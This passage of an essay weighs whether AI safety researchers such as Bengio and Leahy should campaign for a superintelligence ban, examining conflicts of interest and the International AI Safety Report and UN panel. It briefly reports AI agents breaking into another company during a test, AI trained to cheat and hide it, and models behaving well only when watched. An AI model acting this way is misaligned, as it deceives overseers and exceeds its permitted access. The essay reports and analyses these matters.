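Neel, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed in the comments. He thought a ban had little chance of passing and that governments would probably implement it badly. He thought that if he called for one publicly, either nobody would notice or the company's leaders would start to see safety researchers as troublemakers, which would make the leaders harder to influence. He also doubted that more than 50 employees, out of thousands, would speak out, or that doing so would sway policymakers who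 had already heard from scientists as famous as Geoffrey Hinton. He asked readers who suspected him of corruption to remember that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis".

Another commenter, Nate, replied that politicians notice what the companies' researchers leave out. He argued that a researcher who warns of a lot of risk might only want more funding, but one who says "please shut everyone down including me" is harder to misread. He thought even 12 respected people in one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

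Neel conceded that podcast listeners who assumed he was speaking his mind fully might draw some wrong conclusions. He thought his influence inside the company justified this risk. That is reasonable if the influence is real, but the outsiders who end up misinformed cannot check whether it is.

The thread also showed that speaking out can have milder consequences than people fear. A former OpenAI employee said he had felt a vague fear of talking publicly while he worked there, but in hindsight he often could not identify anything specific to be afraid of. Someone working on capabilities at Anthropic was about 70 per cent confident that a moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. He wrote that expressing such views inside the company had not caused him much trouble. An OpenAI employee opposed a pause on AGI but said he would support a ban on dangerous superintelligence.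 These people chose to comment, so they may be unusually bold, but readers still learned something from their answers.

Bagiński and Buteau weakened their case by also asking outsiders to praise employees who speak out and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who do not. One commenter warned that people would then make more extreme statements than they believed. The authors replied that they never wanted to force people to support things they did not believe in. But if a community rewards only one answer, listeners can no longer tell who is giving it sincerely, which defeats the purpose of asking for candour.

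Candour is a reason for researchers to disclose their views, which takes much less time than campaigning. Christiano did enough with one post, and someone who thinks a ban would be a mistake need only say so. The argument would count against Dalrymple only if he were hiding a policy he wanted, and there is no evidence that he is.

### Dependence

In April 2026, shortly after announcing his move to ControlAI, Leahy gave a more demanding argument. He granted, for the sake of argument, that somebody had a research plan that would eventually produce a superintelligence people could control. He then argued that it would be too dangerous to carry out:

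1. To build a controllable superintelligence, a project must first learn a great deal about how to build superintelligence of any kind.
2. An uncontrolled one is far easier to build and lies on the same technical path, so the project will know how to build it first.
3. Somebody may then build it. The researchers could do so by accident, an employee could leave with the knowledge, or a rival could read the papers.
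4. A project can prevent this only through complete secrecy, through a method so isolated from other AI research that it helps nobody build an uncontrolled system, or through a global ban with strong enforcement.

Leahy knew of no project with an answer to this problem. He concluded that a ban has to come before anyone considers starting such work.

#### Whether the two paths are the same

The history of the field gives the second premise some support. *What just happened?* (2026) argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the previous decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning as a result.

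One critic used similar history against Leahy. GPT-3.5 was much more useful than GPT-3, the critic wrote, mainly because OpenAI had trained it on human feedback to do what people wanted. The critic concluded that anyone who builds a superintelligence for a purpose will have to solve safety along the way. This is a good reason to think companies will make their products obedient enough to sell, but it does not show that the same methods will control a system much cleverer than its makers. And if safety work makes AI more powerful, Leahy is right that it overlaps with capabilities work.

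The overlap varies between safety programmes. Safeguarded AI's firewalls and proof tools do not require anyone to build a superintelligence, so Leahy's argument barely applies to them. It applies more to Scientist AI, because someone could turn that system into an agent.

#### Whether research can narrow the gap

Another reader compared safety research to writing a textbook. If the instructions for building a safe superintelligence became easy enough to follow, people would tend to build a safe one. A ban gives researchers time to write the book, and progress in research reduces how much time they need.

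Suppose, with invented figures, that companies could build an uncontrolled superintelligence in five years and a safe one in fifteen. A ban would have to delay the uncontrolled one by ten years. Now suppose a safety programme brings the safe version forward to year eight, but its papers also help others build the uncontrolled version by year three. The ban then has to last only five years. Without a ban, the uncontrolled version still comes first, and two years sooner than it would have without the programme.

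The textbook reply is therefore correct that research can narrow the gap, but narrowing it may not help unless something else covers the rest. Without a ban, the harm the research does depends on how much it teaches people who want to build the uncontrolled version. If it teaches them nothing, it does no harm and might eventually close the gap by itself. Nobody has measured either quantity. Another reply in Leahy's defence was that no developer can know how large the gap is, and that each will cut corners because it does not trust the others to wait.

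#### Whether the first unsafe system would win

A commenter who appears to work at a leading AI company thought the world could survive an unsafe superintelligence if safe ones had the vast majority of the computing power, because they could use part of it for defence. Others answered that attack may take far fewer resources than defence, since a system with little computing power might still help someone release smallpox. They pointed out that the unsafe system could be the company's own best model, running on the company's servers. The commenter said his company was monitoring for this.

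His reply works only if the safe systems come first, or if the unsafe one takes a long time to do serious damage. Leahy denies the first condition. The second is possible, but a company that relied on it would impose a large risk on everyone else.

#### A weaker version, and what a ban would cover

The dependence argument does not require a shared technical path. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a treaty proposal, starts from the simpler point that researchers may need a lot of time to learn how to align AI. Under some plans for winning a race against China, they might get only a couple of months. This version is easier to defend because it is true whenever the research takes longer than the race allows, even if the research doesn't help anyone build anything dangerous.

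In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* (2026), Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its precursors, such as computing power and today's AI systems. They argue that a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, but should restrict precursors only through international agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined. These agreements would include inspections and penalties such as sanctions.

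They oppose an American ban on new data centres partly because algorithms keep improving. They cite an estimate that training GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 originally, while training an equivalent model now costs about $73. Companies barred from building data centres could therefore use existing ones to run much more powerful models. By the same reasoning, a ban on superintelligence would probably be hard to enforce by counting chips alone. Inspectors might also have to monitor research, including safety research that improves algorithms.

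Even if Leahy is right that the research needs a ban, not every researcher has to campaign for one, because somebody else could win it. His argument also puts the ban before the research, so a researcher who fully accepts the argument should stop working on controllable superintelligence until governments act. Leahy's career is consistent with this, since he now campaigns full time.

### Responsibility

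Bengio's reasons are more personal. "I should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier", he said in a November 2026 interview with CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He had concentrated on making AI more intelligent and applying it to problems such as disease and climate change, and had thought too little about what else might follow.

He now wants researchers at AI companies to look honestly at the consequences of their work, and said they should reconsider what they are doing if they care about humanity and democracy. He included safety staff, who "in some ways, are contributing to this". Bagiński and Buteau judge employees less harshly, since they would accept one who stayed and spoke out.

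People who helped cause a danger have a good reason to help reduce it, but that doesn't tell them how. Bengio could have done only technical research, but he thinks that would not be enough, because even if he solved the alignment problem "as a scientist", people could still use very powerful AI against each other for wealth, power or hatred. He was also careful not to treat his regret as expertise on treaties. He was certain that companies must stop making ever more capable systems they may not be able to control, but he called the right way to slow down, and the regulation it would need, an interesting discussion that people should have.

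The same reasoning could apply to Leahy, because EleutherAI made powerful language models available to anyone who wanted them. It applies less strongly to researchers who never worked on capabilities, though they might still have a duty to speak if they know about a danger that lawmakers have not heard of.

#### What lawmakers do not know

Alfour (2026) writes in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that most of the lawmakers ControlAI meets have never heard of superintelligence or of the risk that it could cause human extinction. He designed ControlAI's plan for briefing lawmakers, and he divides the work into getting their attention, informing them, persuading them to care and getting them to act. He thinks persuasion is the easiest step, because people already want to stay alive.

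If that is true, experts have been worrying about the wrong problem. Alfour says ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year and 112 supported its campaign, although many experts had warned it that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction and had recommended more respectable subjects. He accuses the AI safety community of repeatedly finding clever reasons to do something other than tell people about the danger, and technical safety work is one of his main examples. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) similarly argues that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in research, though its author discloses that he runs a think tank that does such advocacy.

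Alfour has good evidence against the prediction that politicians would refuse to listen, but much weaker support for his claim that persuasion is easy. The statement the lawmakers signed warns about superintelligence but asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is less than a ban. As one reader told him, lawmakers may need only information to sign a vague statement, but passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money requires persuading people of the worldview behind it. Alfour replied that he wants a series of public commitments, each harder than the one before. That plan is sensible, but persuasion would matter most at the hard steps.

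Evidence from the public also points the other way. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. This suggests that informing voters about extinction may not be enough to make them demand a law. It does not refute Alfour's account of his meetings, because a lawmaker in a private briefing may react differently from a member of the public reading a message.

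In *tlevin's shortform*, tlevin argues for smaller requests because radical proposals can make their supporters and allies look unreasonable, whereas a small success is hard to reverse and makes the next request smaller. He admits he knows of little systematic evidence on either side.

Alfour's own method gives some reason to think respectability matters. The evidence he shares most often with lawmakers is the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which he describes as signed by company chief executives and top academics. The statement contains no argument, so it persuades almost entirely because of who signed it. Alfour can do without a respectable reputation of his own partly because he can rely on the signatories' reputations.

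### Where Leahy and Bengio part

Leahy and Bengio both want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence under present conditions, but they disagree about what researchers may do until then. Leahy's argument counts against any programme that tries to build a safe superintelligence without a ban in force, and he calls even the attempt deeply immoral. Bengio is developing Scientist AI now while he calls for a slowdown.

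LawZero could answer that its project is different because it is working on a predictor without goals of its own, but on Leahy's argument, designing it that way would offer little protection if companies build a superintelligence. The predictor guarding the superintelligence would have to be at least as capable, and anyone who obtained that predictor might be able to add goals.

Bengio has a better answer, which is that the problem is urgent. He told CBS News that things could go wrong sooner than he had thought before the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company during a test. LawZero has therefore turned to shorter-term goals. It wants to show that developers can train AI without teaching it, almost systematically, to cheat and hide the cheating. He said current AI is like drivers who slow down only where they know there are speed detectors,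 and that he wants AI to be like drivers who believe God is always watching.

A method like that could be useful for systems companies are already building, whether or not a ban passes. It might also make those systems more reliable and therefore more valuable, which would give companies more money for the race. Bengio is betting that this effect is small compared with what the companies are already doing themselves. If he waited for a ban that never came, companies would still build their systems, and he would have no tested alternative to offer them.

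## The case that campaigning costs a researcher the standing of a neutral expert

Bengio has an alternative to offer, so he stands to gain from his own warnings, and a sceptical listener may wonder whether this affects what he says. Critics of researchers who campaign also raise three other concerns, any of which could apply to a researcher without the others. Researchers who have publicly committed to a position may find it hard to report results that undercut it. Their technical standing may lend weight to political claims outside their expertise. One campaigner's conduct may also damage officials' trust in the whole field.

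### Interest

On its home page, LawZero calls the current way of building frontier AI "dangerously flawed" and then introduces Scientist AI under the heading "Our solution". When it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, LawZero (2026) again began with the warning. It said that recent incidents had shown AI systems crossing safety boundaries and that the world urgently needed alternatives, and then that it was developing one. Someone who does not believe the warning has much less reason to pay for the alternative.

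LawZero is a nonprofit, so no shareholder profits from the alarm. But scientists also want staff, computing power and proof that they were right.

Bengio signed the pause letter more than two years before he launched LawZero, so LawZero's need for money cannot explain why he first raised the alarm, though it could affect how he describes the danger now. Sincere people can also come to have a stake in being believed. A chemist who discovers that a common solvent is poisonous may well start looking for a safer one, and she then benefits if people believe her warning about the first.

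In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that his new research had improved his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026). This optimism doesn't show that his judgement is independent of LawZero's interests. It would be evidence of independence if LawZero benefited only from alarm, but LawZero gains most when people think both that the danger is severe and that Bengio's remedy is promising.

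#### Who pays

Some of LawZero's donors also support policy campaigns. One of its launch donors was the Future of Life Institute, which organised both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, according to Waters (2025), in *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*. Another was Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, whom Longterm Wiki lists among the institute's founders. LawZero thanks Tallinn on its home page for support through Founders Pledge and through Survival and Flourishing, a donor-advised fund. Fortune (2026) groups the institute with another LawZero backer, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), as "existential-risk funders".

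Such donors can influence the research without telling Bengio what to find. An organisation that worries about extinction will tend to choose scientists who already worry about it, and those scientists can then hire others who agree. Even if each of them reports honestly, research that supports the worry might grow faster than research that could dispel it. That is a reason to be cautious about the balance of the literature, but not to reject a particular result.

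LawZero's other backers have different interests. NVIDIA sells the chips companies use to train ever larger models, and would probably lose sales if governments imposed the slowdown Bengio wants. The Gates Foundation gave a grant for AI that is safe and also "capable of improving scientific research", as LawZero's executive director put it. In the September 2026 announcement, Canada's AI minister praised LawZero for strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity", and the industry minister mentioned good jobs. Support from these funders gives LawZero a reason to promise a useful product rather than to exaggerate the danger.

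Government of Canada (2025) also named Bengio as a member of the advisory board for an alignment research fund that it was joining with Britain. The following February, Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) mentioned LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, and the funding commitment came in September. There is no evidence that he used the advisory role to obtain the money, and a Canadian government that wanted safer AI could hardly have overlooked him. Still, officials who ask him how dangerous AI is should know that his organisation receives public money to deal with the danger.

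LawZero responds to such worries by saying it chose to be a nonprofit "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures" (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). The claim is reasonable for markets, because no investor can demand an early product, but harder to accept for governments now that two of them may be providing most of its money.

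#### What LeCun accuses Bengio of

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and has criticised both men's warnings for years. As Meta's chief AI scientist, he told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who want to protect their business by banning open research and open-source code, Business Insider reported. In the same week, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said that big technology companies were exaggerating existential risks to squash open-source competitors.

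In using the word "inadvertently", LeCun was saying that other people could profit from Bengio's warnings, which could be true even if Bengio had nothing to gain from them. LeCun's sharper remark, that some people are "deluded or biased by their vested interests", was about "people like Dario", meaning Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He made it in an argument about jobs in April 2026, according to Financial Express' *AI Guru Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s Dario Amodei ‘deluded’*.

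A month later LeCun called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and said they were depressing some high school students, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). He also thinks the fears are wrong, but his complaint about the harm to students is separate, since an accurate warning can depress people too. None of these remarks is an accusation that Bengio lets his funders affect his science.

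#### The same test for the critics

LeCun has interests of his own. When he defended open-source AI against Hinton and Bengio, his employer was releasing its own models openly. He has since founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to build AI that reasons and plans with world models, according to the blog post *The Billion-Dollar Disagreement* (2026). In an interview that also covered his plans for the company, he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

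At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and opposed slowing development, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He also said that today's AI does not understand the real world well enough and that robots will need a completely new kind of system. Bengio and LeCun both say they are building something better than current AI, which Bengio considers dangerous and LeCun considers limited. If this position makes Bengio suspect, it must make LeCun suspect too, and LeCun also has investors who will want a return.

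His worry about regulation has the same problem. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports that he fears large technology companies will shape the rules to protect themselves from new competitors. He may well be right, but he has an interest in the outcome because he runs one of those competitors.

At Conjecture, Leahy had a commercial interest in warning people about AI they couldn't understand, because he was trying to sell an understandable alternative. In his new job he has no technical product to promote, but a campaigner's organisation also needs donors who think the danger is serious.

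### Commitment

Public commitments, like money, can make a researcher reluctant to change his mind. If LawZero found a cheap adjustment to ordinary training that stopped models from deceiving people, it would be excellent news, but it would also weaken the case for a ban and make Scientist AI less distinctive. Bengio would have to disappoint people who had signed petitions with him, and his opponents would quote him for years.

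The problem is most serious for the International AI Safety Report, because its chair has signed a petition to prohibit superintelligence. A chair can influence which studies get a full discussion and which get a sentence, without anyone writing anything false. The report's many contributors would probably notice a crude distortion, but a slight difference in emphasis is harder to catch, especially if many of them share the chair's concerns.

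Researchers can still change their minds after taking a public position. Bengio said in 2023 that he would probably not have signed the pause letter a year earlier. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a June 2023 article about Conjecture by two anonymous authors, describes several reversals by Leahy on whether to release language models. In 2019 he planned to publish his full copy of GPT-2, but others persuaded him to wait. By 2021 he was arguing that releasing large models would help alignment research, and in 2022 he announced a secrecy policy at Conjecture that was among the strictest at any AI company. The article treats these reversals as a reason to doubt that the secrecy would last, but they also suggest that he can abandon a position after defending it in public.

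That evidence is limited because Leahy made these changes before he campaigned for a pause, and Bengio was moving towards the view he now defends. A better test would be whether a campaigner publishes a finding that damages his own campaign, and there is no confirmed example of either man doing this. Dalrymple did something similar when he gave up part of his own programme's plan, but he had no public campaign to withdraw.

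A researcher can make it easier to give up a position later by saying in advance what would change his mind. Bengio and his co-authors partly did this in July 2026 by proposing experiments that their predictor could fail. The superintelligence statement is less useful for this because it makes the end of the ban depend partly on scientific agreement, so a scientist who signed it would help to decide whether his own condition had been met.

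### Borrowed authority

LeCun made this objection in the argument about jobs. "Don't listen to him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic", he wrote, according to Financial Express, and he recommended several economists who had spent their careers on the subject. The advice is fair, partly because he included himself and partly because someone can know how to train a neural network without knowing how quickly a law firm will stop hiring graduates.

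The case for banning superintelligence mixes several kinds of claim:

- Current training methods can teach an AI system to deceive people. Bengio's expertise covers this directly.
- A superintelligence might escape human control. His expertise helps, but nobody has built such a system to study.
- Governments could agree on a ban, detect violations and punish them. People who have negotiated or inspected arms treaties know more about this than he does.
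- Avoiding the danger is worth giving up, or delaying, what superintelligence might provide. This is a judgement about values, on which a Turing Award carries no special weight.

An audience may hear all four from a famous scientist and give them equal credit. The scientist can prevent this by saying which is which. Bengio did so with CBS News by treating the best way to slow down as an open question. He can't do that when he signs a petition, because his name appears under the whole text.

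The prize cannot settle the technical dispute either, since LeCun has it too. Daou (2026), describing a discussion with both men in *Safety vs Innovation*, thought their disagreement made it compelling. An official who hears only one of them might not realise that they disagree.

#### The charge against Conjecture

Bengio's scientific standing is real, whatever he uses it for. The 2023 critique of Conjecture, by contrast, alleged that the company had claimed a standing it did not have. The critics, a technical safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the community, wrote that they had heard of Conjecture presenting itself to governments as "experts with stature" in AI safety. Because their sources had asked for confidentiality, they gave no details of what Conjecture had said or to whom, and they acknowledged that this made it difficult for the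 company to respond.

The critics rated most of Conjecture's research below the average machine-learning conference paper. They thought Conjecture published isolated observations without testing them in other settings, picked its evidence selectively and did not say how confident it was in its hypotheses. It had published no peer-reviewed articles. They also thought cognitive emulation looked extremely challenging, from the little they could see of it.

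They also questioned Leahy's 2019 claim to have replicated GPT-2, which had helped to make him known. His model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 43.79 on a standard test, while OpenAI's full GPT-2 scored 18.34 and even its smallest version scored 29.41. Leahy had already admitted publicly that his evaluation was faulty, and the critics gave him credit for that. They thought even a partial copy was impressive for an undergraduate.

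Conjecture called the draft "a hit piece". It said the critics had relied on outdated strategies and on private conversations, and that it could not answer properly because they had obscured the details of those conversations. It agreed that its research output had been weak and pointed out that it had already said so publicly. It also believed that most of the article came from confidential discussions with funders in 2022. The critics replied that more than 90 per cent came from public information and their own impressions, and that the charge of misrepresentation did not come from those discussions.

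Conjecture offered to debate anyone in public and to help create a questionnaire for every AI organisation to answer about its safety plans. The critics edited their tone and corrected some passages but kept the charge about governments. They said they did not have the capacity for a debate.

Some readers thought the critics had set the wrong standard for research. Marius, who had his own criticisms of Conjecture, argued that it had labelled most of its posts as preliminary and never meant them to be conference papers. He thought that publishing early made work easier to criticise and so improved it. The critics answered that a team of about twenty with $10 million should have produced more.

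#### Who counts as an expert

The commenter TurnTrout asked what "experts with stature" meant, because the critics had stated a personal judgement as if it were common knowledge. The critics replied that they did not rank Conjecture with researchers at several nonprofits, universities and AI companies, mainly because they thought its research was poor. Senior researchers they had spoken to did not consider it a top alignment organisation either.

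Erik, a safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, thought people who talk to governments should be judged on whether they have thought deeply about the problem, understand AI in general and know the range of opinion among safety researchers, rather than on their research output. He thought Leahy did decently well on these points, judging mostly from Leahy's talks and podcasts. He could name people he considered more expert, but "closer to 10 than 100" of them.

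If Leahy asks a minister to rely on cognitive emulation, the minister needs to know how good Conjecture's research is, but a well-informed person with few publications may explain perfectly well why some people fear superintelligence. Erik said it would be bad to present views that are very controversial among safety researchers as agreed truths. He did not know whether Conjecture did this, and the critics had not clearly accused it of doing so.

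### Spillover

Borrowed authority misleads officials. Campaigning can also harm other researchers, because an official who has one bad meeting with an alignment researcher may refuse to meet another. Conjecture's critics had heard reports that its policy work was reducing goodwill among policymakers. They worried that alarmist outreach could make existential risk less credible and prevent other people from forming important relationships with governments.

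These reports were also confidential, so it is hard to tell whether the officials disliked exaggerated credentials or the policy itself. If a minister becomes less friendly to the field because someone honestly told him that companies should stop building superintelligence, the field has lost goodwill even though nobody behaved badly.

Conjecture said that disagreements about strategy had turned into accusations about its reputation. It thought people accused it of "unilateral action" because it had criticised members of the San Francisco Bay Area safety community for supporting companies that were racing to build superintelligence. The critics replied that they shared some of those concerns and that such views had played no part in their assessment. They stayed anonymous, saying it would be professionally unwise to give their names, so readers cannot check whether they competed with Conjecture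 for money or influence. The critics had warned readers not to assume that they were unbiased.

The worry about acting alone has a sound basis. Suppose ten groups each consider a meeting that would in fact do harm, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking it would help. The chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

Requiring the groups to agree first has a similar drawback. If the meeting would help and each of ten groups has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly objecting, requiring unanimity would block it 65 per cent of the time. The groups could instead consult one another without giving anyone a veto. This would have addressed part of the critics' concern and left Conjecture free to ask for a ban.

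ControlAI's later success with British lawmakers gives some reason to doubt that blunt warnings drive politicians away. But those lawmakers had agreed to a meeting, and Alfour's figures do not measure whether anyone else in government became less willing to meet other safety researchers. Journalists may have reacted differently. One reader of the critique said most news articles quoting Leahy seemed better for quoting him, though he admitted he was no expert on public relations.

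Spillover is difficult to judge because opinion within the field is divided. The critique of Conjecture had a net score of 154 from 136 votes on the Effective Altruism Forum, but 24 from 105 votes on LessWrong, another forum popular with safety researchers. If people who know the field well disagree this much about whether the critique was fair, an official who has met one alignment researcher has learned little about the others.

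### A motive for bias and evidence of it

A critic can use a researcher's motive to decide where to look for bias. But the critic can show that the bias exists only by finding something wrong with the work, such as an omitted result or a claim that goes beyond the evidence.

In one small case of overselling, LawZero's research director claimed more for Scientist AI than the 2026 theorem shows, although a careful reader could correct him from the rest of the announcement. Start-ups with no interest in policy oversell too, and nothing connects this case to Bengio's view of a ban.

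Outsiders can also read the posts to check the complaint that Conjecture selected its evidence. But the research the critics examined in most detail dates from March to November 2022, before Leahy signed the pause letter. If that research was weak, the team's inexperience, which Conjecture had acknowledged, is a more likely cause than his support for a pause.

When both sides of a dispute have a motive, pointing to motives doesn't settle it. Bengio took the Hugging Face incident as a sign that the danger was closer. LeCun, according to El Destape, said OpenAI's agents had done what their designers built them to do, and blamed people for failing to isolate them properly. Each man's explanation suits the organisation he runs, and both explanations could be partly true. An official deciding how far to believe either man should ask what instructions the agents had, what they did, and whether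 better isolation would have stopped them.

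## The case for separating the two roles

Few officials have time to investigate an incident like that, so they rely on somebody else's summary of the evidence. Defenders of a third view would let a scientist with strong policy opinions help write the summary, as long as institutions keep assessment, research and campaigning separate. Readers who dislike the scientist's campaign could then still use the assessment.

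In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes an issue advocate, who uses expertise to win support for one policy, from an honest broker, who sets out the available choices and leaves the decision to others. Pielke accepts both roles but objects to advocates who present themselves as neutral.

### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. According to the Office of the Chair's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report and placed its secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute. Mila also supplies secretariat staff.

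Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe their procedure in the second edition. Bengio leads a writing team of more than 30 people. Specialists from outside the team read early drafts, which the team then combines into a single text. An advisory panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations reviews that text, as do a group of senior scientists and reviewers from companies and civil society. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition. The writers then decide which comments to accept. The national nominees give only technical feedback, so a government that dislikes a passage can object through its nominee but cannot remove it.

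This protects the report from governments but leaves a lot of power with the writers and their chair. According to the disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent Bengio's views, but he has ultimate responsibility for it and oversaw its development from beginning to end.

The report's main safeguard against advocacy is a rule against making specific policy recommendations. The writers can tell governments that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that most such efforts are voluntary, but they leave governments to decide whether to require them.

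Readers sometimes miss the rule. *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary from the sustainable development institute IISD, states that the report recommends layering several approaches to managing risk. The mistake is easy to make because a clear account of which safeguards work sounds like advice to use them.

The rule also does nothing about the choice of subjects. The first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's environmental impact. The second leaves these out and concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It explains that this choice followed extensive consultation, that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies cover the broader concerns. Those are good reasons, but a minister who reads only this report will learn much more about loss of control, which Bengio, its chair, campaigns about, than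 about biased hiring software. The choice of subjects is probably the first place to look for any influence he has had on the report.

#### How the 2026 edition treats disagreement

The experts disagree most about how quickly AI will improve, so the writers describe several possible futures. They think progress by 2030 could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. For this edition they also drew on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. LeCun and Bengio could both accept this range, but a policymaker still has to decide which future to prepare for.

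The contributors also disagree with one another. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the superintelligence statement alongside Bengio, is a senior adviser. So is Arvind Narayanan, who is known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology". His co-author on that argument, Sayash Kapoor, is in the writing group. Their presence means that people with a reason to object saw the text before governments did, though it does not prove that the writers gave each side the right amount of space.

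No government, contributor or outside critic is confirmed to have objected that Bengio's campaigning makes him unsuitable to chair this report. They may be satisfied with the procedure or may not have thought about it. The closest published criticism concerns a different body that he also helps lead.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. Desmarais (2026) reports that 117 countries voted for the appointments, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, therefore opposed the panel before it had written anything or chosen its chairs.

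On 3 March 2026 the panel's members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The panel's findings do not need UN approval. Under its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), members serve in a personal capacity and produce a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Governments discuss what to do about the findings in a separate body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

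#### Bengio's own argument for separation

Bengio defended this division when he presented the panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026. An AFP reporter said that the UN's climate panel had also spent years describing the science, that this had not worked, and that many of its experts had then begun telling governments what to do. She asked whether the AI panel should be able to make recommendations too.

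According to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different kinds of thing, and that mixing them distorts the truth. He mentioned the political wrangling over the climate panel's executive summary. People who had seen that process had advised the AI panel to keep science and policy apart. He added that he and Ressa, like many scientists, were very active in policy discussions outside the UN.

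The most prominent campaigner of the three also defends separation, in his case by separating the occasions on which he speaks. He can call for a ban at one event and chair a panel that makes no recommendations at another. This is consistent, and more honest than pretending to have no opinion, but it requires him to keep track of which role he is in.

The 1 July briefing shows how hard it is to keep the two roles separate. Bengio declined several invitations to make recommendations. Then, asked about journalism, he said AI could be developed in ways that were "heavily focused on honest answers and factuality", and that society could choose these even though they might not be the most profitable. He did not mention LawZero, but the description fits Scientist AI. Asked later how to fill gaps in the evidence, he said the report highlighted the value of more investment in research outside the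 leading companies, including at universities and other independent organisations. LawZero is one such organisation. Neither answer was improper, and many scientists with nothing to gain would have said the same. Still, a listener would have had trouble telling whether Bengio was speaking as co-chair or as the founder of LawZero.

Ressa had the same difficulty at a General Assembly briefing on 19 June. A few minutes after Bengio explained that the panel does not make recommendations, she told the delegates, "we recommend, but you must create and implement policies". The automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) shows that governments also disagreed. India warned the panel against prescribing policy, whereas China hoped its recommendations would be practical and actionable.

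#### Conflicts of interest

Candidates for the panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. When the European Union asked in June how the panel handled conflicts in practice, Ressa listed ongoing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who could attend meetings and see documents. She said members raised any concern about undue influence openly among themselves.

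Outsiders cannot check much of that. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the panel had published no declarations of members' interests. They noted that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. They want the AI panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee with rules on when a member must step aside. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she does not oppose having one.

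The founding resolution does not specify how the panel should run itself. Oweke, who negotiated over the panel for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles, and blames political expediency. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to set the rules of procedure, so Bengio helps to write the conflict-of-interest rules that will apply to him.

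Most of the conflicts of interest that critics have raised involve companies or states. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly at large American technology firms. Ukraine was worried about an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Tucker and colleagues came closer to Bengio's case when they wrote that the preliminary report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrored the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They named nobody, said they did not doubt these members' integrity, and asked how the panel had ranked its topics. None of these critics objected to a co-chair who campaigns.

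Conflict-of-interest rules may be the wrong way to address that objection anyway. The EU's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which scientists who advise on the AI Act may not be employees or contractors of an AI provider. A rule like this would probably exclude the four members from technology firms, but it would not stop anyone from signing a petition to ban superintelligence. Requiring Bengio to declare his petitions would add no information, because they are already public. A panel worried about them would need a different kind of rule, such as having someone else edit the chapters on the subject of his campaign.

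#### Dissent, and two reports with one chair

Bengio told the General Assembly that each panel member could read the finished text and either approve it or have a disagreement stated at the end, so that nobody could veto the majority view. No member had a disagreement stated in the preliminary report.

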